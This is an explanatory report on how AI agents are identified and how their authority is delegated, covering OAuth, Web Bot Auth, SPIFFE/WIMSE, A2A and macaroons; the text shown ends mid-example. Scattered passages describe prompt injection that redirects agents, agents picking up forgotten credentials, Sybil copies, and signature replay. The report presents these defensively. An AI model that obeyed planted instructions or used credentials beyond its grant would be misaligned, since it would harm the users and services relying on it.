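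McGuinness estimates that registering every copy of an agent as a separate client would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year for 1,000 agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day. Separate registrations would also obscure which program the copies run, and the program is the only thing the service evaluated.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most Internet standards, took up the question at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Its OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, the group that works on identifying running processes. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers, and admits that the community has "not always been terribly precise" about the difference between software and a running copy of it.

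Flanagan thinks the answer depends on why a service wants to identify the agent. If a trip goes over budget, working out who should pay requires a record of the entities involved and the authority each one had. A service that wants to offer agents a more efficient way to book may only need to know that its visitor is an agent. A service can sometimes check that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted that authority.

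### Four hard cases

Suppose the travel company copies Ana's agent a thousand times for the summer rush. Every copy has the same model and system prompt, so an airline that recognised agents by either would have to block all thousand to stop one. Process certificates or instance identifiers would let it block only that copy. But they don't help with a Sybil attack, in which somebody gains influence in a network by creating many false identities. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an operator could run hundreds of copies to inflate its numbers in a vote or a reputation system. Giving each copy its own identifier might make this easier, unless the service knows they all belong to one operator.

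Another problem arises if the airline lets the agent in because of how it behaved yesterday, but the operator has since rewritten the system prompt or switched to another model. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model and to measurements of its behaviour, so that a secret model swap could be detected. But an honest upgrade also changes the hash, and an agent that became a new party with every upgrade could never build up a track record.

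*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July, separates an agent instance's identifier from its description. The instance keeps its identifier when its cryptographic keys change, and its model is listed in a separate, optional claim. If the operator changes the main model, whoever vouches for the instance must issue fresh evidence before the instance can obtain more tokens. This seems the better design, because a service can decide for itself which changes matter. However, the agent may send individual operations to other models without updating the claim, and the draft defines no claim for the system prompt, so the instructions could change without any change in the token.

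Suppose Ana's agent hands seat selection to a sub-agent that another company runs. The sub-agent may have a different model, configuration, process and operator, so only the authority Ana granted connects it to her. When both agents run on the same platform, McGuinness's draft would keep the parent agent's name in every token its sub-agents receive, so a compromised agent couldn't drop its identity by starting new agents. When the sub-agent runs on another company's platform, the draft adds no rules and relies on whatever arrangements the two companies have made.

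The last case is an agent that serves two users, say Ana and her colleague Ben. Under Chan and colleagues' definition this should be two instances, because an instance belongs to a particular user. In McGuinness's article a user's session is not an instance, and one instance can serve many customers. His draft is looser and counts "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime" as an instance. The disagreement matters in practice because, if the agent keeps one shared memory, Ana's travel plans might turn up in a conversation with Ben, and an investigator would want an identifier for the whole shared system. The airline, though, needs to know which of them is buying the ticket, and it can learn that only from the grant.

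### Agent IDs

Since no single name covers all these cases, one response is to attach several kinds of information to one name. Chan and colleagues propose an "agent ID", which they compare to an aircraft's tail number. It would contain at least a unique identifier for an instance, and could also hold a description of the underlying system, certificates about the agent's properties, and a link to a legally responsible person or company.

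Existing identifiers do part of this job. An OAuth token can help a service trace what an agent did there, but it can't link the agent's activity across services, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one. With an agent ID, investigators could find out that the same instance had harmed customers of three companies, or that one agent had split a harmful task among several sub-agents. A service could also restrict only the instance that was causing trouble.

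The information in the container is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because sites with something to hide had more reason to want the seal. Agent IDs could also attract applicants with something to hide.

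Agent IDs also aren't much use until they are widely adopted, and they carry risks. An attacker might steal one, or might learn which websites an agent visits and plant malicious instructions there. A service that deals with both agents and ordinary programs can't demand an ID from every visitor, because ordinary programs don't have one. An agent's operator could therefore avoid the requirement by passing the agent off as an ordinary program.

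### Identity in MCP and A2A

Two protocols now carry much of the traffic that such an ID would describe. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool, such as a search of a company's customer records, and a client on the agent's side calls it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created and donated to the Linux Foundation, lets agents find each other and exchange tasks.

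Otsuka and colleagues describe identity as outside MCP's scope by design. A single deployment can involve many parties. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists a user, a host program, clients, servers, separate servers that issue tokens, and the databases or services behind them. Because MCP uses OAuth to control access over the web, it has inherited OAuth's problem with client identifiers. According to McGuinness, an MCP server sees only the platform's client identifier, so it can't distinguish between agents on that platform. Otsuka and colleagues add that a tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it.

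MCP's openness makes even the client identifier less informative. Users expect to connect any client to any server, and developers can't register in advance with thousands of servers they have never heard of. OAuth has an automatic method, in which the client sends a server its name, logo and contact details and gets an identifier back. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, objects that this gives the server no basis for trusting the client. Anyone can register under any name, and the server can't detect an impostor, so the identifier shows only that somebody registered.

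The OAuth group's proposed replacement, a November draft titled *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), uses a web address as the client identifier. The server fetches the client's details from that address. An impostor can still copy the name and logo but can't publish them at the real developer's address without taking control of it. This ties the identifier to a web domain, as website certificates do. The identifier still refers to a program and its publisher, and a thousand copies of the program could share the same address.

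A2A comes closer to naming an agent. Each agent publishes an agent card at a standard location on the web, listing its name, address, skills and authentication requirements. The publisher can sign the card, but no outside party confirms which model the agent uses or whether it behaves as described. The card identifies a configured agent, and all copies of the agent running at that address share the card. A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols.

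### How organisations identify agents now

Most organisations do not yet seem to be considering how to identify separate instances of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has it can use it. When ten agents share a key, the service can't determine which of them sent a request, or whether the sender was an agent at all. Other organisations let agents use the credentials of human employees.

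These figures come from a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and AI agents and therefore benefits if customers think their agents are poorly controlled. Otsuka and colleagues don't give the number of respondents, how Gravitee found them, or the wording of its questions. The two percentages may come from different questions. The respondents may also not know their own systems well, since organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern agents, yet on average monitored or secured only 47.1 per cent of them. The numbers are probably best read as a sign that shared keys are common.

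NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, likewise says that people have quickly made a habit of sharing their personal and work credentials with agents. The post draws on public comments and discussions with companies. It also warns that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where others can find and use them.

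### Is the problem new?

Otsuka and colleagues think engineers can't build agent identity by extending systems made for people and must design it from first principles. They argue that an agent has no body to anchor its identity and no legal standing of its own. Its working context also resets often, and its behaviour can't serve as a stable signature because the agent can respond differently to the same input. Ramil and colleagues make a similar case and say that nobody can reliably pick out one agent among thousands with an identical structure.

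Many of the engineers who maintain the existing standards disagree. According to IETF (2026) minutes, a presenter at a June meeting of the WIMSE group attacked the "illusion that everything is new" and argued that agents are simply running programs. At an OAuth meeting the same month, George Fletcher said he had asked the AI model Claude to find recent proposals on agents and delegation. It found 32 from the previous six months, and according to the IETF (2026) minutes, all of them referred to existing OAuth work. This suggests that few of the proposals' writers wanted to start again, though it doesn't show that OAuth is adequate. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton and Campbell, 2026), a proposal with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, also builds on OAuth and gives each agent an opaque identifier that nobody may reassign.

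NIST takes a middle position that leans towards the engineers. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined the agency's project to show how existing standards apply to agents. In its August post, NIST describes shared credentials, permanent keys and overly broad access as decades-old problems in identity systems, but accepts that some of the difficulties are new. An agent with a broad instruction may try many routes to its goal, and may find and use forgotten credentials along the way.

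The case for starting from first principles relies heavily on comparing agents with people. Agents look much less strange when compared with other software. A mail server has no body or legal standing either, and administrators have always been able to copy one. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate certificates for running processes as ready for production, and they cite the payments company Block, which already uses such certificates with OAuth. Agents do differ from other software in that something they read can redirect them while they work. A better identifier would not solve this serious problem, since the agent would have the same name before and after it was redirected.

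The engineers' case is strongest inside a company, which can issue an identifier to every agent it runs and reject all others. NIST concedes that consumer services have a harder task because they have little or no control over how a visitor's agent identifies itself.

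## How can an agent prove which party is sending its requests?

An airline that sells to the public can't issue identifiers to its visitors' agents, so it has to judge them by what they send. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that the IETF is developing, would let an agent sign its requests so that any website can check the signature, even if it has never dealt with the agent before. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). One of its editors works at Google and the other at Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites.

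### Why the older methods fail

The User-Agent header is easy to fake, and Meunier and Major point out that it also has to serve two conflicting purposes. An agent that operates Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but may also want to signal that it isn't an ordinary browser.

Many operators publish a list of the IP addresses (network addresses) their agents use. Addresses are harder to fake than a header, but most operators rent their computers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and also publishes them in its own list. An address on an operator's list is therefore only weakly tied to that operator, and another customer may use it next month. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from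 its previous users.

An operator could also agree on a secret with each website and have its agent send it with every request. This works for a few partners, but an agent that may visit any site would need a secret for each one. If the operator used the same secret everywhere, any site could use it to impersonate the agent at the others, and after a leak the operator would have to contact every site. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the sites need only the public key.

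### A signed request, step by step

Suppose the company that runs Ana's agent wants airlines to recognise it. The company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called the key directory, at a standard location on its website. When the agent requests a page of fares, its software adds three headers to the request.

| Header | Contents |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the company's public keys |
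| Signature-Input | A list of what the signature covers, the times it was created and expires, an identifier for the key, and the label "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The signature must cover either the name of the website receiving the request or the full address of the page. It also covers the Signature-Agent header and the details in Signature-Input, so extending the expiry time or substituting another company's address makes the signature check fail.

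The airline's server then does the following:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent header and looks for a saved copy of the keys from that address.
2. If it has none, it fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection. The website's certificate confirms that the reply comes from the host named in the address.
3. It picks the key whose identifier matches the one in Signature-Input. This identifier is a hash of the public key.
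4. It checks the signature and the expiry time, and saves the keys for later requests.

The second step lets a stranger choose an address for the airline's server to contact. A malicious visitor might give the address of a machine inside the airline's private network, or of a server that replies with a huge file. Meunier and Major advise websites to refuse internal addresses and to limit the file's size and the time spent fetching it. A website can also leave the whole check to a company such as Cloudflare that handles requests before they reach the site.

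If the fetch fails, the airline has learned nothing about the visitor. Under the draft, websites should distinguish an "unverified" request, which they lack the information to judge, from an "invalid" one, which failed the check. They should also keep any keys they have saved, so that an outage at the operator's website doesn't make its agents unrecognisable everywhere at once.

### Why the address is the identifier

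Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by the web address from which the website fetched the keys. Operators need to replace their keys regularly. If the key were the identifier, a website could not connect the new key with the old one, and the operator would lose its track record with every replacement.

When the identifier is an address, the operator can easily replace a key without changing the address websites see. It adds the new key to the directory before signing with it, leaves the old key there until it expires, and then removes it.

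The address has to be the one the website resolved by fetching it and finding a key there that verifies the request. Until then, the Signature-Agent header is only a claim, like the User-Agent header, and the draft forbids websites from basing any policy on it. The website also discards anything after a question mark in the address when it records the identifier. Otherwise, an operator could create any number of identifiers for one set of keys by adding meaningless text to the end.

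An attacker could still impersonate the travel company to a website that saved keys without recording where each one came from. The attacker would first send a request naming its own address, so that the website fetched and saved the attacker's key. It would then sign a second request with the same key but name the travel company's address. The website would find the matching saved key, accept the signature, and attribute the request to the travel company. The company could not detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because the website would never fetch the company's directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

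The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but a website that has saved a copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until that copy expires. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for 24 hours, so they could accept a thief's requests for up to a day after the operator removed the key.

### What a valid signature proves

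According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the request. They list three things it doesn't show:

- who operates the agent
- whether the agent is benign
- whether the request is authorised

The design closely resembles DKIM for email and shares some of its limits, including weakness against lookalike domains. The airline can tell that two requests came from the same address, but not that Ana asked for either. If the company signs for every copy of the agent with one key, as the draft expects, the airline also can't tell which copy is calling. An operator that wants websites to distinguish two of its agents should give them separate keys and directories.

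The draft is meant to help websites recognise honest agents, and it does not try to stop an operator from switching to a new address. The identifier is therefore much more useful for granting access than for blocking it. The airline can reserve extra access for agents with a good record, since a new address has no record. But if it blocks an address for bad behaviour, the operator can get another for the price of a domain name or stop signing requests. The draft states that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender, so the airline would have to rely on whatever methods it used before.

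Even the link between the key and the address depends on other parts of the Internet. The airline relies on a web certificate to confirm which host supplied the directory, and an attacker who obtained a false certificate and diverted the connection could substitute their own directory. The certificate also identifies only the host, so on a site where many people can publish pages, one of them might publish keys at an address that appears to belong to the site's owner. The standard location for the key directory avoids this, because web standards reserve it for whoever runs the domain. The draft also allows keys at other addresses, including in the client metadata documents that the OAuth group is developing, but a website that relies on the domain's reputation should look for keys in the standard location.

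### Reusing someone else's signature

The signature in the draft's sample request is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours. It covers the name of the website and the Signature-Agent header, but not what the agent is asking for.

Suppose Ana's agent sends such a request for a list of fares, and a thief copies its three headers. Encryption hides the headers from eavesdroppers on the network, but a company that relays the traffic could see them, and so could anyone who can read a log containing them. For the next three hours, the thief can attach them to any request to that airline. The signature would be valid even on a request to buy a ticket, and the airline would attribute the purchase to the travel company. The thief couldn't use the headers at another airline, because the signature covers the website's name.

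An agent can narrow this by signing more of the request. The most useful additions are the method (whether the request reads a page or submits something), the path (which page it concerns) and a hash of the body (the content submitted).

| Covered by the signature | What a thief can send before it expires |
|---|---|
| Website's name | Any request to that website |
| Website's name, method and path | The same type of request to the same page, with other search terms or content |
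| Method and full address | The same request with other content |
| Method, full address and digest of the body | An exact repeat |

The draft recommends the narrower options but doesn't require them, because most automated traffic only reads pages and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold the whole request body in memory before sending it. The loose version seems acceptable for a crawler that collects public pages, but an airline that sells tickets to agents should require the method, address and digest.

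An exact repeat can also do harm, for example by buying the same ticket twice. To prevent this, the airline can refuse an unsigned or loosely signed request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce, a random value used only once. The airline then rejects any nonce it has seen before. This requires all its servers to share an up-to-date record of used nonces, and the draft lets each website decide whether that is worth the trouble.

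Short signature lifetimes help too, and Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. Their newer examples for testing software last a hundred years so that they won't expire, with a note that programmers should not copy this. They also warn operators against issuing one signature for many requests or asking users to paste long-lived signatures into other companies' tools, because a signature used that way is no better than a password.

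### Credentials for running programs

Companies already have a more thorough way to identify programs on their own systems. It treats an AI agent as a workload. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, in one or more instances. A thousand copies of Ana's agent could therefore be one workload with one name.

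The most established standard for naming workloads is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as a company's computer systems, and a path that names the workload within it. The IETF's WIMSE group is developing a more general standard that includes SPIFFE as one form.

Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE, the standard's reference software, decides which program gets which name. An administrator first registers the properties a program with a given name should have. SPIRE runs a helper on every machine. When a program asks for a credential, the helper checks properties such as the program's user account, the hash of its software package and the cloud machine it is on. If these match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. A malicious program on the same machine can't get another program's credential just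 by asking.

Web Bot Auth has no check like SPIRE's, so a website learns that somebody had the key, but not which software used it or where that software was running. SPIRE's check is a form of attestation (signed evidence about what software is running and where). Its value depends on whether the administrator registered the right properties and the machine reports them accurately.

Two programs with SPIFFE certificates can authenticate each other with mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the website has to present a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. This authenticates each connection separately, and large systems often pass requests through gateways that end one connection and start another. The next program then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

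The WIMSE group has two ways to attach proof of an agent's identity to its request. In the first, the agent sends an identity token, which links its name to a public key, and a freshly signed "proof token" that states the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. Someone who steals the identity token can't use it without the private key. The second uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth, but with stricter rules about what to sign. The agent must sign the request's method, its path, a digest of its content and the identity token, so a thief can't turn a request for fares into a purchase.

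The WIMSE drafts were still unfinished in mid-2026. According to IETF notes from a July meeting, the group discussed the last call (its final internal review) for the credentials draft.

None of this helps the airline much, because the trust anchor for a SPIFFE certificate is usually an authority inside the company that runs the workload. The airline has no reason to accept that authority's statements unless the two companies have an arrangement. Web Bot Auth proves less about the software, but it uses domain names and web certificates, which every website can already check. An operator could sensibly use both, using SPIFFE to control which of its programs can use the key that signs requests to outside websites.

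### Is one name enough?

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) objects that SPIFFE ties a key only to a running workload, but trust in an agent may also depend on its developer, code and operator. It proposes an "agent identity card" with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment. An attacker who took over the operator's systems could then misuse the agent, but couldn't pass it off as another developer's product.

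This would answer one of the questions that Web Bot Auth leaves open, since the card names an operator. But the airline would need a reason to trust four signers instead of one. *InterSAGE* describes a design, and Zou and colleagues leave the proofs, performance measurements and experience of real use to later papers.

### A combined framework for agents

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) that engineers are reinventing existing mechanisms. Their draft, whose contributors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the identity company Okta, combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth into a model they call an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. AIMS describes the jobs such a system has to do, which a company could divide among several products.

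The model arranges the jobs in layers. An agent first needs an identifier, then a credential that ties the identifier to a key, and then a way to receive and renew the credential while the agent runs. Authentication relies on all of these, and authorisation relies on authentication. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier and credentials that expire. It calls permanent API keys an "antipattern", partly because they don't convey identity.

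Most of this would apply to any program, but the draft also bars the language model from accessing the agent's credentials, a rule specific to AI. An agent consists of a model that chooses actions and ordinary software that carries them out, and only the software may handle the keys. A malicious web page might cause the model to reveal everything it can read, but that wouldn't include the keys. The page might still cause the model to request a harmful action, which the software would then sign.

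The issuer can also examine the agent's software and surroundings each time it renews a credential. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that a low-risk agent might need to pass only one such test, while a riskier one might need to pass several independent tests. They don't specify the tests, which leaves each company with a difficult decision, but a single rule that suited both a travel agent and a hospital's records system would be hard to write.

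The WIMSE group has since adopted the proposal, and a working-group draft replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a lot before it becomes a standard or a published guide.

### Signed agent cards

If Ana's agent wants to hand seat selection to another company's agent, it can fetch that agent's A2A agent card and use the signature to check that nobody has altered the card since the publisher signed it. The signature doesn't prove which party is sending a request.

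The seat-selection agent has to verify who is calling with one of the authentication methods listed on its own card, such as OAuth or mutual TLS. The signature on a caller's card does not authenticate the request, because cards are public and an impostor can download one and present it with the signature intact.

| Mechanism | What it identifies | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The web address that publishes the signing key | Whoever controls the address |
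| SPIFFE and WIMSE | A workload within a trust domain | The trust domain's own authority |
| Signed A2A card | The publisher of an agent's description | The publisher |

### Names and directories

After verifying an agent's address, a website's owner may still want to know what the agent is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator describes its agent. The file can include a name, a contact address, the purpose of the visits and the expected number of requests per second. It can also state whether the agent visits in response to a user's request or crawls the web by itself, and which instructions it follows in robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may read on a website.

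These descriptions help a website contact the operator when an honest agent malfunctions. However, the operator supplies all the information in them. An operator can state a limit of ten requests per second for an agent that sends a thousand, though the website can check the stated limit against its logs.

The same proposal defines a registry, a list of addresses where such files can be found. Anyone can publish one, even as a text file in a public code repository, and a website can choose whose list to use. The website fetches the keys itself from those addresses, so it doesn't have to trust the list's publisher to copy them correctly. But it must trust the publisher's choice of agents, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may submit details that belong to someone else. A popular registry could also become a gatekeeper, which is one of the main fears about signing.

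Other directories are for finding agents to work with. The Agent Name Service, a 2025 proposal, is modelled on the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses. An agent's name would include its provider, capability and version, and a program that looked up the name would receive the agent's address and a certificate. Ana's agent could then find a seat-selection service it had never used and check that it had reached the right one, though the certificate wouldn't show whether the service selected seats well.

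Zou and colleagues try to address that weakness by replacing agents' descriptions of themselves with signed credentials. The company that supplies a tool or skill would issue a credential to each agent that has it, and other agents would check the credential before dealing with that agent. This would stop agents from advertising tools they don't have, but only if suppliers issued credentials carefully, and TRUSTe's record with privacy seals gives some reason to doubt that they would.

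### NIST's guidance

NIST has focused on agents inside organisations. In February, Booth and colleagues asked companies how they might identify agents in their systems and what information an agent's identity should include. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, follows the agency's August post and covers how organisations should design systems to manage these identities.

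*Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the project behind the posts doesn't aim to manage access by external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may. So the agency's work applies mostly to the travel company, which has to keep track of its own agents. The airline will need Web Bot Auth or something like it.

### Who signs and who checks

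Some large companies have begun using Web Bot Auth before the standard is finished. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and that year Amazon added signing to the cloud browser it offers to agent developers. Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for many large websites, can check the signatures for their customers. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group has adopted the protocol as a working-group draft, and the version dated 1 September 2026 is on track to become a standard. That version lets websites accept an older form of the Signature-Agent header because some agents still send it.

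Web Bot Auth should spread more easily than the repairs to routing, which bring little benefit until other networks take part. An agent's operator benefits as soon as one website treats its signed requests better than unsigned ones, and a company like Cloudflare can start checking signatures for many websites at once.

The incentive is weaker for operators that expect websites to block them. A scraper that a site would block under its own name has good reason to keep imitating a browser. Websites also can't yet reject all unsigned requests, because most requests, including those from ordinary people's browsers, carry no signature. Meunier and Major expect websites to keep their existing checks and add signatures as further evidence.

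## How can an agent prove what it has been authorised to do, and by whom?

Web Bot Auth can show an airline that a request came from the travel company that runs Ana's agent, but not whether Ana asked for a ticket or what price limit she set. To find out, the airline needs evidence of her delegation that it can check itself.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses Ana's airline password, or a browser where she is already logged in, is impersonating her. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an OAuth standard, defines impersonation as having another party's rights in some context and being indistinguishable from that party there.

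Impersonation can also be limited. An airline could issue a token that works only for searches and expires after ten minutes, but identifies its holder simply as Ana. Delegation also lets the airline identify the agent acting for her.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), warns that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. The problem is worst with agents that click and type in a browser, because they bypass the controls that services build into their programming interfaces.

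Even an honest agent can do harm when a system mistakes it for a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical physician's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it all the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment, which the text-only agent can't process. The agent recommends a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat that it didn't use all the information. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

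### The "speaks for" relation

In 1992, *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, gave computer scientists a precise way to reason about delegation, based on a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if anyone who receives a statement from A may treat it as a statement from B. A and B can be people, programs or communication channels.

If an encrypted connection speaks for a key, and the key speaks for Ana, then a request that arrives over the connection counts as a request from Ana. A service decides whether to allow the request by following these links back until it reaches someone on its list of permitted users. The links have to start with Ana, because an agent can't prove that it speaks for her just by claiming to.

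An agent with Ana's password can act as her in everything her account allows. Lampson and colleagues describe delegation using compound parties, such as "the agent acting for Ana". A service can list this compound party separately on its access list and give it fewer rights than Ana has.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the usual way to set up such a link on the web. Suppose Ana wants her agent to manage her bookings with an airline. The airline runs an authorisation server that issues tokens and a booking service that accepts them.

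1. The agent's software opens the airline's authorisation page in Ana's browser and lists the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes, and one might be "read bookings".
2. Ana logs in on the airline's page.
3. The page shows her the permissions, and she approves them.
4. The airline sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
5. The software trades the code for an access token. MCP also requires it to present a secret that it created in step 1, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
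6. The software sends the token with each request, and the booking service checks its expiry time and scopes.

As South and colleagues point out, OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user is offline, which suits an agent that works overnight. But a scope is usually a short label chosen by the service, such as "make bookings", and the airline can't tell from it that Ana wants to spend at most $600. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a program can ask for permission as specific as a single payment, if the service supports it.

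### Exchanging one token for another

Ana's agent may now want another company's agent to choose her seat. RFC 8693 lets software ask the authorisation server to exchange one token for another. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person the work is for, and can include an actor token, which identifies whoever will do it. The server checks both and may issue a token with contents like these:

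```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "seat-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "airline-bookings",
  "scope": "choose-seat"
}
```

The top-level "sub" identifies Ana, and the outer "act" identifies the agent now acting for her. The "act" nested inside it identifies the agent that held the authority before. A request without an actor token can produce only an impersonation token. Ana's original token can also carry a "may_act" entry, which identifies to the server the party that may act for her.

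This gives the airline a history of the delegation, but the airline can make little use of it. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and describe earlier actors as "informational only". If the airline distrusts an intermediate agent, it has to rely on the authorisation server to refuse the exchange. The history also depends on the server's honesty, because the server signs the token without any signatures from the agents in the chain.

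The standard leaves many decisions to whoever runs the server, including whether to name the actor at all and whether the new token must carry narrower permissions than the old one. McGuinness (2026) writes that OAuth's token types have no consistent way to represent the actor or to show whether it is a person, a program or an AI agent, and proposes one in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

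### Putting the user's signature on the grant

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, a framework meant to let a service verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The framework builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". In OpenID Connect, a company called an identity provider authenticates the user and issues an ID token describing her.

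The framework adds two more tokens. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations, information the patient portal lacked. A delegation token, which Ana signs herself, records what she has allowed. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It also gives an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether she has withdrawn permission, and may summarise the agent's goal.

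Ana's signature makes this stronger evidence than an exchanged token, which shows only that an authorisation server treated her as having agreed. But a signature needs a key, and Ana probably wouldn't manage one herself. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as identity providers without changing what users see. Then the airline would again rely on a company's account of what Ana wanted, unless the key stayed on her device.

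Relying on an identity provider also reduces Ana's privacy. The provider takes part each time her agent signs in to a service, so it can build up a record of the services the agent uses. South and colleagues consider an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and shows each service only the facts it needs. This is more private, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as revocation.

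The framework could also help in legal disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an act that a third party reasonably believed the principal had authorised. Judging what was reasonable is hard when the agent is a program. If the airline can check Ana's delegation, it has less need to rely on appearances. But companies can't expect to escape liability by treating their software as a separate party. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it wasn't responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer.

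### Turning plain language into rules

People prefer to give permissions in ordinary language. South and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that an agent may read and change the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. If an AI model applies this instruction directly, it might misclassify a financial folder, or malicious text might cause it to ignore the limit.

One proposal is to use a model only to write the rules. In one example, the model turns a user's sentence into a list that permits access to the projectAlpha folders and explicitly denies access to one called "financials2023". The user reviews, corrects and approves the list. Ordinary software then enforces it, so a model still can't open the forbidden folder if someone later deceives it.

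This works best for resources such as files and databases, because software can list them. A rule for a task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to write, so South and colleagues recommend restricting the resources and treating limits on the task as guidance.

The user's review is the weak point, because a long policy is hard to compare with the sentence it was translated from. The rules may also not cover a folder created next month, and an attacker might manipulate the model while it is writing them. South and colleagues show where to enforce the rules, but they leave tests of the translation to later work and so don't show how often the rules would match what the user meant.

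### Authority along a chain

An agent that receives a grant may pass part of the job to another agent, which may pass part of it on again. Nobody can pass on authority they don't have, so the last agent's effective authority is the intersection of every grant along the chain:

effective authority = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Attenuation is the rule that authority may become narrower but never wider when somebody passes it on. Suppose Ana allows her agent to spend up to $600 on flights, and her agent allows a booking agent to spend up to $250 on flights from Lisbon to Oslo. If Ana's agent had written $900 instead, the booking agent could still have spent no more than $600.

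*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to limits from outside the chain, such as an employer's policy or the law where the purchase takes place. An agent has to satisfy all of them at once.

An authorisation server can enforce attenuation by issuing a narrower token at every step. According to the OpenID white paper, this keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but each handover has to wait for the server. The alternative is a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

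### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on. The paper presents macaroons as "better cookies". A cookie is a string that a website gives a browser to keep a user logged in, and anyone who steals it can usually do everything the user can.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but recovering the key from the code is impractical. In a macaroon, each code becomes the key for the next one.

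Suppose Ana has an account with a payment service that airlines accept. The service has a secret key, K, which it shares with nobody.

| Who adds the text | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | "Ana's account" | s₀ = HMAC(K, text) |
| Ana's software | "Flights only, at most $600" | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, text) |
| Ana's agent | "Lisbon to Oslo, at most $250" | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, text) |

Each party passes on all the texts but only the latest code, so the booking agent receives the three texts and s₂, which it sends with its payment request. The payment service starts from K, recomputes the three codes in order and checks that the last one matches s₂. It then checks that the payment meets every restriction.

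Now suppose the booking agent wants to buy a $500 ticket:

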